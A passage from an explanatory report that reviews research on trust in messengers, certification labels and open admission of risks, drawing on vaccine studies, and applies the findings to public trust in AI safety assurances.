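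The photo made no detectable difference. But after the meeting, men with Black doctors were 10 percentage points more likely to agree to the flu vaccine. The largest difference was for a cholesterol test, which needed a blood sample. About 62% of men with Black doctors agreed to it, compared with about 36% of men with non-Black doctors. Both groups of doctors persuaded men to accept more of the tests that needed no blood, but only the Black doctors increased demand for the tests that needed a blood sample.

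Alsan and colleagues think the Black doctors communicated better with these patients, who talked to them more about their health. The researchers also surveyed 1,490 other men, Black and white. The men chose a doctor of their own race about half the time when asked who was the most qualified, but nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men did when asked who would understand their concerns. This fits the idea that a shared background affects how caring and understanding someone seems more than how competent they seem.

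With only 14 doctors, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a doctor's race from that of personality. City Journal's *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care*, an opinion piece in the magazine of a free-market think tank, objects that the trial had no proper comparison group of non-Black patients. It is therefore possible that the six Black doctors were more persuasive with everyone. Alsan and colleagues had data on 12 non-Black patients, who accepted fewer of the invasive services from Black doctors, but 12 patients are too few to settle the question.

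The researchers checked how easily chance could have produced their results by relabelling the doctors as Black or non-Black in all 3,003 possible ways. Fewer than 5% of the relabellings gave a difference as large as the real one for the flu vaccine, compared with about 25% for blood pressure tests. The result also held without the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. These checks make luck a less likely explanation for the flu vaccine and blood test results, but the Black doctors could still have shared some other quality that appealed to these patients.

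Reading a safety report on a company's website is more like seeing a doctor's photo than meeting the doctor. If the Oakland result carries over, putting a familiar sort of face beside the report may have little effect, and a conversation with somebody who can answer questions may have more. Besides the messenger, money also had a strong effect. Offering $10 for the flu vaccine raised the share of men who chose it on the tablet by 30 points, before they had met any doctor.

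### Endorsements from party leaders

In 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to refuse the COVID-19 vaccine. Donald Trump, whom many Republicans admired, had endorsed it, so he was an obvious candidate for vaccine researchers looking for a surprising messenger. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans endorsements from either Republican or Democratic leaders. Those who saw the Republican endorsements reported vaccination intentions 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic ones, and 5.7% higher than a control group.

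*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it.

However, most health campaigns reach supporters of both parties. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 15,000 Americans in October 2020 how likely they would be to take a hypothetical vaccine. Telling people that Trump had endorsed it made strong Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing, and reduced the overall share likely to take it by 9 percentage points. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government scientist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear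 difference between the parties.

By April 2021, the same approach worked badly for almost everyone. Baxter-King and colleagues surveyed 7,249 unvaccinated people and found that endorsements by Joe Biden and Barack Obama each reduced the share likely to get vaccinated by about 10 percentage points. Even the Democrats in the survey reacted badly. The researchers suggest that these Democrats may have had little loyalty to their party, or that people may have suspected something was wrong with a vaccine that needed an endorsement. An AI company that hired a celebrity to call its model safe could raise the same suspicion.

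Trump's endorsement did not raise average intentions in that April experiment either, although Pink's and Robertson's teams had found that such endorsements helped. The studies used different samples and different material. Robertson and colleagues showed people Trump speaking about the vaccine, while Baxter-King and colleagues only told them that he had endorsed it.

Official guidance affected the two parties more evenly. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues asked about mask rules and, for half the respondents, added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to the policy the CDC then favoured. Those words raised support for the policy by 6 points, with similar increases among Republicans and Democrats. When they repeated the experiment in September, after the CDC had changed its advice, the effect was 1.5 points.

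All of these effects were on questionnaire answers, but Larsen and colleagues tested whether Trump's endorsement led people to get vaccinated. They made a 27-second advert from clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and in October 2021 spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where uptake was low. About 6 million people saw it. They then compared official vaccination counts in these counties with counts in similar counties where they had not run the advert.

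The researchers estimated that the advert led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 79 and a 95% confidence interval from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. When they instead measured the share of people vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was slightly smaller and was no longer statistically significant, even by their lenient threshold.

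Larsen and colleagues didn't test the advert with another speaker, so even a precise estimate of its effect would not show that it worked because of Trump. Among these Trump-leaning counties, the effect was larger where his support was weaker, which one wouldn't expect if his most loyal supporters were the ones following his lead. Trump had also claimed credit for the vaccines' rapid development, so some viewers may not have thought he was speaking against his interest.

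The Czech researchers measured intentions and vaccinations in the same people, and the two rose by similar amounts. No experiment with a party leader has made the same comparison. Larsen's results cannot substitute for it, because most people in a county never saw the advert, so the average effect across the county would be small even if the advert had persuaded many viewers.

### When health authorities disagree

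In December 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, continued to recommend it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,650 US adults on whose advice they would accept if the two disagreed about this vaccine. Of those surveyed, 42% would accept the AAP's advice and 11% the CDC's, while 16% would accept neither and 32% were unsure.

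Many more people chose the doctors, but nearly half of the public chose neither side. The results were similar for a question about a disagreement between the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in general, over a vaccine's safety. The AMA got 34%, the CDC got 15%, and half of respondents were unsure or would accept neither. A disagreement between authorities may therefore leave many people with no one they are willing to follow, even if one authority is much more popular than the other.

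In the Annenberg surveys, the share of respondents confident that the CDC gave trustworthy public health information fell from 76% in February 2024 to 67% a year later and 60% in February 2026. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found a much steeper fall in trust in the CDC's recommendations, from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later.

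Some of that difference may come from the order of the questions. In Grabenstein (2026), *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, notes that the Harvard pollsters had first asked two questions that mentioned the periods before and during the Trump administration. Those questions could have led people to answer the next one as Democrats or Republicans.

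The CDC came under new leaders, including Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. Trust in the agency then rose slightly among Republican voters, from 63% to 67%, and fell among Democrats and independents, according to Grabenstein, roughly as the theory of shared values would predict. But even with their party in control of the government, more Republicans said they would accept the AMA's advice on a vaccine's safety than the CDC's if the two conflicted (31% to 13%), according to a November 2025 survey reported in CIDRAP's *Poll shows Americans trust AMA over CDC when it comes to vaccines*.

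People's opinions of vaccines changed much less than their opinions of the CDC. In the Harvard poll, trust in the CDC fell by 27 points, but the share who thought childhood vaccines were "very safe" fell by only 6, from 63% to 57%. In October 2026, the health policy research organisation KFF (2026) found that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines remained high in both parties, although about half of parents wrongly thought that spacing vaccines out was healthier. A month later, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reported that more than seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination, still a smaller share than in earlier decades.

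Americans have heard about these vaccines for years from many people besides the CDC, and 86% of Annenberg survey respondents were confident in their own doctor or nurse. People have no such history with a new AI model, and most don't have a trusted professional to ask about it. If the public loses confidence in one official source, trust in an assurance about AI could therefore fall further than trust in the measles vaccine has.

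### Scientists and journalists on AI

Americans have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of other scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using surveys from 2023 to 2025. Respondents rated each group's credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. AI scientists received the worst ratings overall, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences, a concern measured under prudence.

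This suggests that an AI scientist could persuade people about how a model works without convincing them that releasing it is wise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that opinions did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as more people came across AI in daily life. Unfamiliarity therefore probably wasn't the whole problem.

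Political ideology and media habits predicted people's opinions of AI scientists much less well than their opinions of climate scientists, which suggests that an AI messenger's apparent party mattered less than a climate messenger's. But Pew's surveys show Republicans and Democrats moving apart on AI companies and regulation between 2024 and 2026, so a messenger who appealed to both parties in 2024 may not do so now.

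In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) directly tested whether the source of a message matters, though the messages were about AI's environmental impact rather than its safety. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read nothing or one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy in buildings, and two described how much electricity AI uses. One text in each pair referred to a scientific study or a scientist's analysis, and the other referred to a news article. Respondents then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

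The table shows how far each text moved the average rating compared with reading nothing.

| Text | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| AI can save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The text's content mattered a great deal, but its source hardly mattered. Of all the opinions and preferences the researchers measured, the source clearly affected only one, whether people would prefer a fridge with AI. Brodeur and colleagues note that an earlier study of home heating choices also found that a message's content mattered but the messenger did not.

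But the sources differed very little. The paired texts were almost identical, with phrases such as "a recent news article" in place of "a recent scientific study", and the news articles were also reporting scientists' findings. Neither version attributed its claims to anyone with a product to sell. Respondents might have reacted differently if half of them had been told that the figures on energy savings came from a company that makes AI.

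How much the source matters may also depend on the subject. Someone who reads that AI could cut a building's energy use by 8% can consider the figure itself, whoever supplied it. The statement "the risk of catastrophe is low" gives readers much less to evaluate, so if Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right, they will rely more on their trust in the speaker. Brodeur's result is therefore good evidence that a small change of source doesn't matter for a detailed factual claim, but weak evidence that people would believe a developer and a government institute equally about a model's safety.

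### Former employees and company critics

An employee who resigns from an AI company to warn about its models has usually given up a good salary to do so. That is a reason to give the warning more weight than a competitor's complaint. The employee may also know things that outsiders don't. But former employees can have grievances, book contracts or shares in a rival, and the public may not know which of these apply.

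The Annenberg survey of health agencies offers some indirect evidence. Sixty-seven percent of Americans were confident that career scientists at the agencies gave trustworthy information, compared with 43% for the agencies' leaders. People may think that staff know as much as their leaders but have less reason to mislead anyone. However, these leaders were unusually controversial, and the scientists had not resigned or accused anyone of wrongdoing. Employees of an AI company may also own shares in it, which gives them a financial interest that government scientists don't have in their agency.

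A critic might also persuade people because warnings are persuasive, whoever gives them. In Brodeur's experiment, the negative texts moved opinions of AI's environmental effect further than the positive ones did. They also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the positive texts did not make them more optimistic. The positive texts were about buildings and the negative ones about AI more broadly, so bad news may not be more persuasive in general. Even so, a researcher could not learn much about how persuasive critics are by comparing a former employee's warning with a chief executive's reassurance, because both the speaker and the message would differ.

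A fairer test would have each speaker call the model safe in one case and dangerous in another. Suppose an engineer who had left the company that makes Ruth's assistant said that its next model was dangerous. Ruth might believe him because he had worked there, because he had quit, or because she already disliked the company. If he said instead that he had left over pay and still thought the model was safe, her dislike of the company would no longer be a reason to believe him, so her response would show more about how far she trusted him.

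## Do audits, certificates and official approval persuade people?

A certificate from an outside body gives people something to rely on besides the claims of a company or its critics. In several experiments people trusted an AI system more when it had a certificate, but in others the certificate made no difference, even when the certifier was well known. The difference probably depends a lot on what the researchers told people the certificate meant. Most of these experiments used imaginary products such as hiring software and smart fridges, so they give only indirect evidence on whether an audit would persuade people that a powerful model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

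### How a certificate works

Suppose half the AI systems on sale are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay £100 for a good one and £40 for a bad one, but they can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, £70. If a good system costs £80 to make, its makers lose money and leave the market, leaving only the bad ones. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a faulty car. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, since users often can't judge a system's quality even after using it.

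Buyers can use a certificate to tell good systems from bad ones if it is much harder to get for a bad system. For example, the maker of a good system might pay £10 for an inspection, while the maker of a bad one would pay the same fee plus £60 for repairs. Buyers who know this will pay £100 for a system with a certificate and £40 for one without. The extra £60 is more than the first maker's £10 but less than the second maker's £70, so only the first profits from getting a certificate. Buyers can then rely on the certificate without understanding the inspection.

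A real example is the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation developed for digital services in general. A company volunteers its product, and outside auditors check it against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts reviews their report, and the company must correct any faults before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

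### Labels that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested this label on 302 Swiss adults. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one everyday use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated both systems again, imagining that each had earned it.

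Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes system and from 67 to 73 for the everyday one. Willingness to use them rose by about 8 points and 5 points respectively. But nobody rated the systems twice without hearing about the label, so we can't tell how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked people whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Someone who had just said yes might have felt obliged to give a higher score.

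Comparing separate groups avoids this problem. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) used this method in three experiments. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob would decide who got an interview. Some saw an invented label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw no label. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how competent MyJob seemed, how well-intentioned it seemed, and how strongly they intended to use systems like it.

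In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by nearly a point and intention to use it by 1.1 points. In the second, with 232 people, the same label raised both by more than two points. A fuller version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust in competence by 2.6 points. The researchers recruited both groups through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young, well-educated people living in Germany.

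The third experiment tested the fuller label on 846 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. The label raised trust in competence by about 0.8 points, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment, and intention to use by about 0.6 points. Labels raised trust in all three experiments, but the size of the effect varied too much for any of these figures to reliably predict a real label's effect.

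People's stated intentions to use MyJob are also hard to interpret. An applicant doesn't choose the software an employer uses to sort applications, just as Ruth, the bookkeeper, didn't choose her AI assistant, so the answers may measure approval more than any decision people could make.

### Certificates that made no difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect people's trust, but trust in the system did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the idea that a certificate only makes people decide whether to trust the certifier instead of the AI, when they can't check either. But people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general, including of AI, so the certifier's reputation might not fully explain the increase.

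*Formal verification for roboadvisors* used a certifier that almost every German knows. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to hand over to an online bank's adviser. For one group the adviser was an AI system called FinBot, with no information about its quality. Another group learned that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, the agency best known in Germany for checking the safety of cars. (TÜV has an AI department, but it was not yet certifying AI systems.)

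A third group learned that experts had formally verified FinBot, meaning they had proved mathematically that it behaves in a particular way for every possible input. A proof might show, for example, that an adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who has asked for a safe one. Ordinary testing can't show this, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

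| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in the AI. People invested imaginary money, and the median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser. Tausch and colleagues suggest that verification may change people's behaviour without their noticing. But the differences in average investment between the three AI groups could easily have been due to chance, and a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values gave the same result. People also favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so the median could have moved a long way if a few people had chosen differently. The experiment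 therefore gives little reason to think that verification changed what people did.

Verification did make people more confident that they understood how the adviser worked (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the AI with no information). That confidence may have been misplaced, because the researchers explained verification only briefly and thought many people might not have understood it.

People reacted much more strongly to the adviser's results. At the end, the researchers told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Participants told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 among those told of a loss. The ratings differed this much even though the researchers had mentioned that market conditions were partly responsible, and even though a proof of how the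 adviser works is better evidence of its quality than one run of returns. An AI company with a clean record might gain more trust from that record than from an audit, even if the record was mostly luck.

### Why the experiments disagree

All four teams asked people about imagined situations, so that can't explain why their results conflict. Whether the certifier was real or invented doesn't explain much either, since the invented label in de Almeida's experiments raised trust, while TÜV's name did not.

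The wording of the explanations may matter more. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI, which the European Commission's expert group had proposed. Tausch and colleagues told people which standards TÜV's certificate covered, then added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". These two messages probably had different effects. The second is closer to what a careful auditor would write, so the experiments with the most encouraging results may have described certificates too generously.

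The groups without a certificate also differed. Tausch and colleagues gave theirs no information about FinBot's quality. In de Almeida's third experiment, everyone read that some AI systems had earned a label for trustworthy AI, and the comparison group then read that this one "has not received a certification label". Some of those people may have assumed the system had failed certification. If so, the gap between the groups would include a loss of trust in the unlabelled system as well as a gain for the labelled one.

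Tausch and colleagues discuss another explanation, which Wischnewski's team had drawn from research on websites. A seal may help a product that people somewhat distrust, but add nothing once trust has passed a "tipping point". Scharowski's results fit this, since trust rose more for the high-stakes systems, where it had started lower. But de Almeida and colleagues found that the label worked about as well for hiring and university admissions as for music and television recommendations. And people rated their trust in FinBot at only about 3 out of 5, so a certificate had plenty of room to raise it.

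It is unclear whether certificates make an AI system's failures more damaging. A summary by OwnYourAI, a website that condenses research papers, describes an experiment in which people were slightly less vigilant before using a certified AI than an uncertified one (3.67 compared with 3.87), but were more disappointed if the certified system then proved unreliable. This is weak evidence because the summary is second-hand. Tausch and colleagues also expected a certified adviser to lose more trust than an uncertified one after losing money, but their results did not clearly support this.

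### The certifier and the verdict

Most Americans say in polls that they want independent testing of AI, and experiments suggest that others also care who does the testing. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran conjoint experiments on certificates with 203 Germans. The certifying organisation mattered most, and a company's certification of its own product had almost no effect. Another survey experiment, with 3,002 people, found that firms got credit for auditing their AI systems, but less for internal audits than for external ones.

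Trust also depended on what the certifier had examined. For high-risk uses, Kahdan and colleagues found that people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for how the company had developed it or for its overall system of managing AI. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the management system seemed to work best. Advertising well-run procedures might therefore reassure people about a music app but do much less to reassure them about a tool that diagnoses cancer.

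Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label and heard that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit. One interviewee wanted audits done by a non-governmental organisation with the necessary expertise and no interest in the result. But audits vary in how independent they are, and people who read "independently audited" on a label can't tell whether the company could have vetoed the report, as Anthropic could with METR's.

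An audit's findings can also influence people who see them. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label that graded each product's trustworthiness from low to high. Higher grades raised people's trust in the product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth, but did not change their opinion of the brand. If the same is true of AI developers, a company could earn a top grade for one model without persuading anybody that the company itself is careful.

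Kahdan's experiments compared certifiers and Pfeuffer's compared grades, so they can't show whether people care more about who did the audit or what the auditor found. People can learn little about the findings from an ordinary certificate, because a system that barely passed gets the same logo as one that passed easily.

### Systems without a certificate

A missing certificate is hard to interpret because the maker may have failed the audit, decided against applying or never heard of the scheme. Pfeuffer found that people rated products with no label about the same as products with a middling grade. A company that expects a low grade would therefore do better to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

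People may rate an unlabelled system lower when they can compare it with a labelled one. In de Almeida's third experiment, each person rated two systems. For some people one of the two had a label, and for the rest neither did. The unlabelled system scored 3.92 out of 7 for competence when the other system had a label, and 4.21 when neither did. Intention to use it was lower by a similar amount, but ratings of its good intentions were not clearly lower.

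This pressure on unlabelled systems would be useful if they were worse than labelled ones, because their makers would have a reason to improve them and apply for certification. But it would also hurt small developers with good products and no money for an audit, and de Almeida and colleagues warn that a slow or biased certification process would add to the harm. The effect would probably be weaker outside the experiment, where nobody points out that a product has no certificate.

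Governments can avoid the ambiguity by making everyone take part. Erlei and colleagues review evidence from other markets. Food companies with healthier products tended to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while the rest often did not. Mandatory labels exposed the less healthy products too, and people changed what they bought. Prominent hygiene grades led customers to choose cleaner restaurants and led restaurants to improve their practices. Public report cards on healthcare providers also influenced patients, but some providers became choosier about whom they treated in response. Erlei and colleagues note that most of this evidence comes from products that are simpler to regulate than AI. Unlike a restaurant inspector looking for a dirty kitchen, an AI evaluator may not know what a dangerous capability looks like until somebody finds it.

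### When people have something to lose

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which choosing a bad AI system cost people money. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a photo showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned a small sum for each correct answer. The researchers set up good systems to be right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%, and expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

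Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a badge with each system's accuracy in tests. Every good system had a high-accuracy badge, so a low score always meant that a system was bad. But a third of the bad systems also had high-accuracy badges, because a system can do well in tests and still do badly in use.

The table shows how often people who used an AI system picked a bad one. The last column shows how often they would have done so by picking at random among the systems with high-accuracy badges.

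| Bad systems out of ten | Picked a bad one, no badges | Picked a bad one, with badges | Random pick among high-accuracy badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 6% | 13% |
| 6 | 57% | 35% | 33% |
| 9 | 92% | 85% | 75% |

The badges helped people avoid bad systems, and people earned clearly more with the badges when three or six of the ten systems were bad. But the badges made no clear difference to how often people used AI at all. This is roughly what calibrated trust requires, because people chose better systems without becoming more accepting of AI.

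When nine of the ten systems were bad, the badges hardly helped. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have found the badges harder to use, but the high share of bad systems explains most of the decline. Three of the nine bad systems had high-accuracy badges, as did the only good one, so even someone who used the badges sensibly would pick a bad system three times out of four. An audit that is informative when most developers are careful can therefore be nearly useless when most are careless.

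Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems but saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though the good system was probably far more accurate than they were. Some may have preferred their own judgement or disliked giving up control. Even a perfect audit might not lead people to use the system that passed it.

The badges in the experiment came from the researchers, who had no product to sell, and participants had little reason to suspect them of lying. The experiment therefore tested whether people can use reliable information about AI. People judging a real audit must also decide whether its information is reliable, which is harder.

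### Seals that are too easy to earn

In the earlier example, a bad system's maker had to spend £70 to get a certificate. Suppose the inspector grows lazy, or depends on fees from the companies it inspects, and starts passing bad systems for £20. Every maker will now buy a certificate, so it will no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones. But buyers who haven't heard about the change will trust the certificate as much as before and go on paying £100, at least until enough of them are disappointed.

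MyJob was fictional and had never been audited, but an invented logo and a few sentences of explanation were enough to raise people's trust. A dishonest certifier could copy both. Since the labels in these experiments worked without any inspection behind them, the results suggest that a company could benefit as much from a meaningless seal as from one it had earned.

People also tend to read more into a seal than it promises. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early days of online shopping in which a seal covering a website's business and security practices led customers to expect better products. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label, and only two had correctly understood "fair user interaction", one of its four headings. Some interviewees pointed out that the label did not cover how accurate an AI system was, and worried that it could lead to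 blind trust. Of the survey respondents, 81% said they would rather use an AI system with the label, but only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI.

Privacy seals on websites show what could go wrong with AI certificates. In 2014 the company TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers through its privacy seal programme. Lins, Greulich and colleagues report in *Why so skeptical?* that consumers have recently become more sceptical of web seals. That scepticism is healthy where seals are weak, but people who can't tell weak seals from good ones may stop believing the good ones too.

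Signals that are hard to fake are one possible defence against false assurances, but they may not win more trust. Formal verification is a good candidate, since a proof takes a great deal of computing and a specialist can check it. Tausch's participants nevertheless trusted a formally verified adviser no more than one they knew nothing about, while de Almeida's participants gave extra trust to a system with a made-up logo.

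## Does admitting risks and failures cost trust or build it?

Admitting a drawback tends to make people less willing to accept a product, but it can raise their trust in whoever admitted it. Experiments on vaccines have found both effects. Experiments on AI have mostly measured trust in the system rather than in its maker, and they suggest that a frank warning does little to reduce that trust. An organisation seems to lose more trust when somebody else reveals what it left out.

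### Open and vague messages about a vaccine

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine. Others read open messages, which described either its good or its bad features.

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that open messages about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Open messages about neutral or favourable facts increased support. Vague reassurance didn't raise acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, says vague messages make people feel that officials may be misleading them. People who read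 about a drawback also hesitate, but in his view "this hesitancy is reason-based", so officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having.

Admitting a flaw can lower trust in one product but raise trust in the next. Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, thinks that 20 in every 100 AI models have a serious flaw. If a company never publishes flaws, she learns nothing from its silence about a new model and should put the risk at 20%. If the company publishes half the flaws, it will admit flaws in 10 of every 100 models and stay silent about the other 90, of which 10 are flawed, so its silence should lower her estimate to about 11%. If it publishes every flaw, she can conclude from its silence that the new model has no serious flaw.

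When the company admits a flaw in its current model, Ruth may well avoid that model. But she learns that this company publishes flaws, so she has more reason to believe it when it reports none in the next model. This works only if the company can find its flaws and Ruth remembers its earlier admission. Petersen's experiments did not follow people until they were offered another vaccine, so the long-term benefit is still a prediction.

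Openness does not always reduce trust. A British trial from April 2021, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, compared a message meant to persuade people to get vaccinated with a balanced account of the evidence. People found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, about nuclear power, had similar results.

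The wording of an admission matters too. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 people in the United States and Britain. Adding "very low risk" next to the figure for a side effect raised willingness to take the vaccine by 3 percentage points, and comparing the risk with that of dying in a motor accident raised it by 2.4 points. Both additions help readers make sense of a small number, but a careless or dishonest company could write "very low risk" beside the figure for a risk that isn't very low.

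An authority can also express more doubt than the evidence supports. In November 2025, the CDC began to emphasise that a link between vaccines and autism could not be ruled out, although scientists agree that there is no link. An international team tested the new wording in an online survey of nearly 3,000 Americans, according to BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine. The University of Erfurt, which took part in the study, reports that the wording reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated and their trust in health authorities.

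Petersen's open messages lowered acceptance but raised trust, while the CDC's new wording lowered both. This difference may have arisen because the CDC was casting doubt on its own earlier advice, so readers had to conclude that it was wrong either before or now. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), the researchers do not object to openness about uncertainty but want authorities to keep it in proportion to what is known. If an AI company said it "could not rule out" catastrophe for every model, however weak, the statement would be true but would not help anyone tell a worrying model from a safe one.

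### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In December 2015 the Philippines licensed Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. It began giving the vaccine to schoolchildren the next year. In November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine posed a risk to people who had never had dengue. The government suspended the programme, but by then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. Researchers had estimated that 80% to 85% of children in the target group had already had dengue. If that was true of the vaccinated children, roughly 125,000 to 165,000 of them had not, and their parents had no easy way of knowing.

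*Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo, 2018) compared surveys from before and after the announcement. The share of people who strongly agreed that vaccines in general were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the figures for effectiveness were almost the same. Some loss of confidence in Dengvaxia was reasonable, but the announcement gave parents no new reason to doubt the measles vaccine.

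The figures count only people who "strongly agree", so they don't distinguish people who moved to milder agreement from people who turned against vaccines. By the end of 2019, confidence had also recovered somewhat, more in the importance of vaccines than in their safety. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined six Philippine surveys in a statistical model and estimated that strong agreement that vaccines are safe was still 23 percentage points lower at that time than in late 2015, with a wide plausible range of 6 to 40 points.

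The scare probably also changed what parents did. De Figueiredo's team found signs that it had reduced uptake of routine vaccines, and *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television, links the fall in vaccination to later outbreaks of measles and polio.

Other countries received the same news from Sanofi and changed their guidelines without a comparable crisis, so the company's honesty alone doesn't explain the loss of trust in the Philippines. There, politicians and the press blamed the officials who had bought the vaccine and the scientists who had assessed it. In LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, Heidi Larson calls the announcement "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment". The surveys can't separate the effects of the announcement, the political fight, and parents'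 anger that their children had already had the injections.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, American health agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six people who had recently received it developed a rare blood clot in the brain. They lifted the pause ten days later. Some critics feared that the pause would discourage vaccination.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of about 89,000 American internet users between late March and mid-May. It counts unvaccinated people as hesitant if they intended to wait or to refuse vaccination. The last row of the table multiplies the first two rows to give a rough estimate of the share of all respondents who were hesitant.

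| | Before the pause | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| Hesitant, among the unvaccinated | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Hesitant, among everyone | 42% | 43% | 40% |

Hesitancy among the unvaccinated was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause, then levelled off. Hesitant people made up about the same share of everyone surveyed throughout, so much of the rise probably came from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and began to rise during it.

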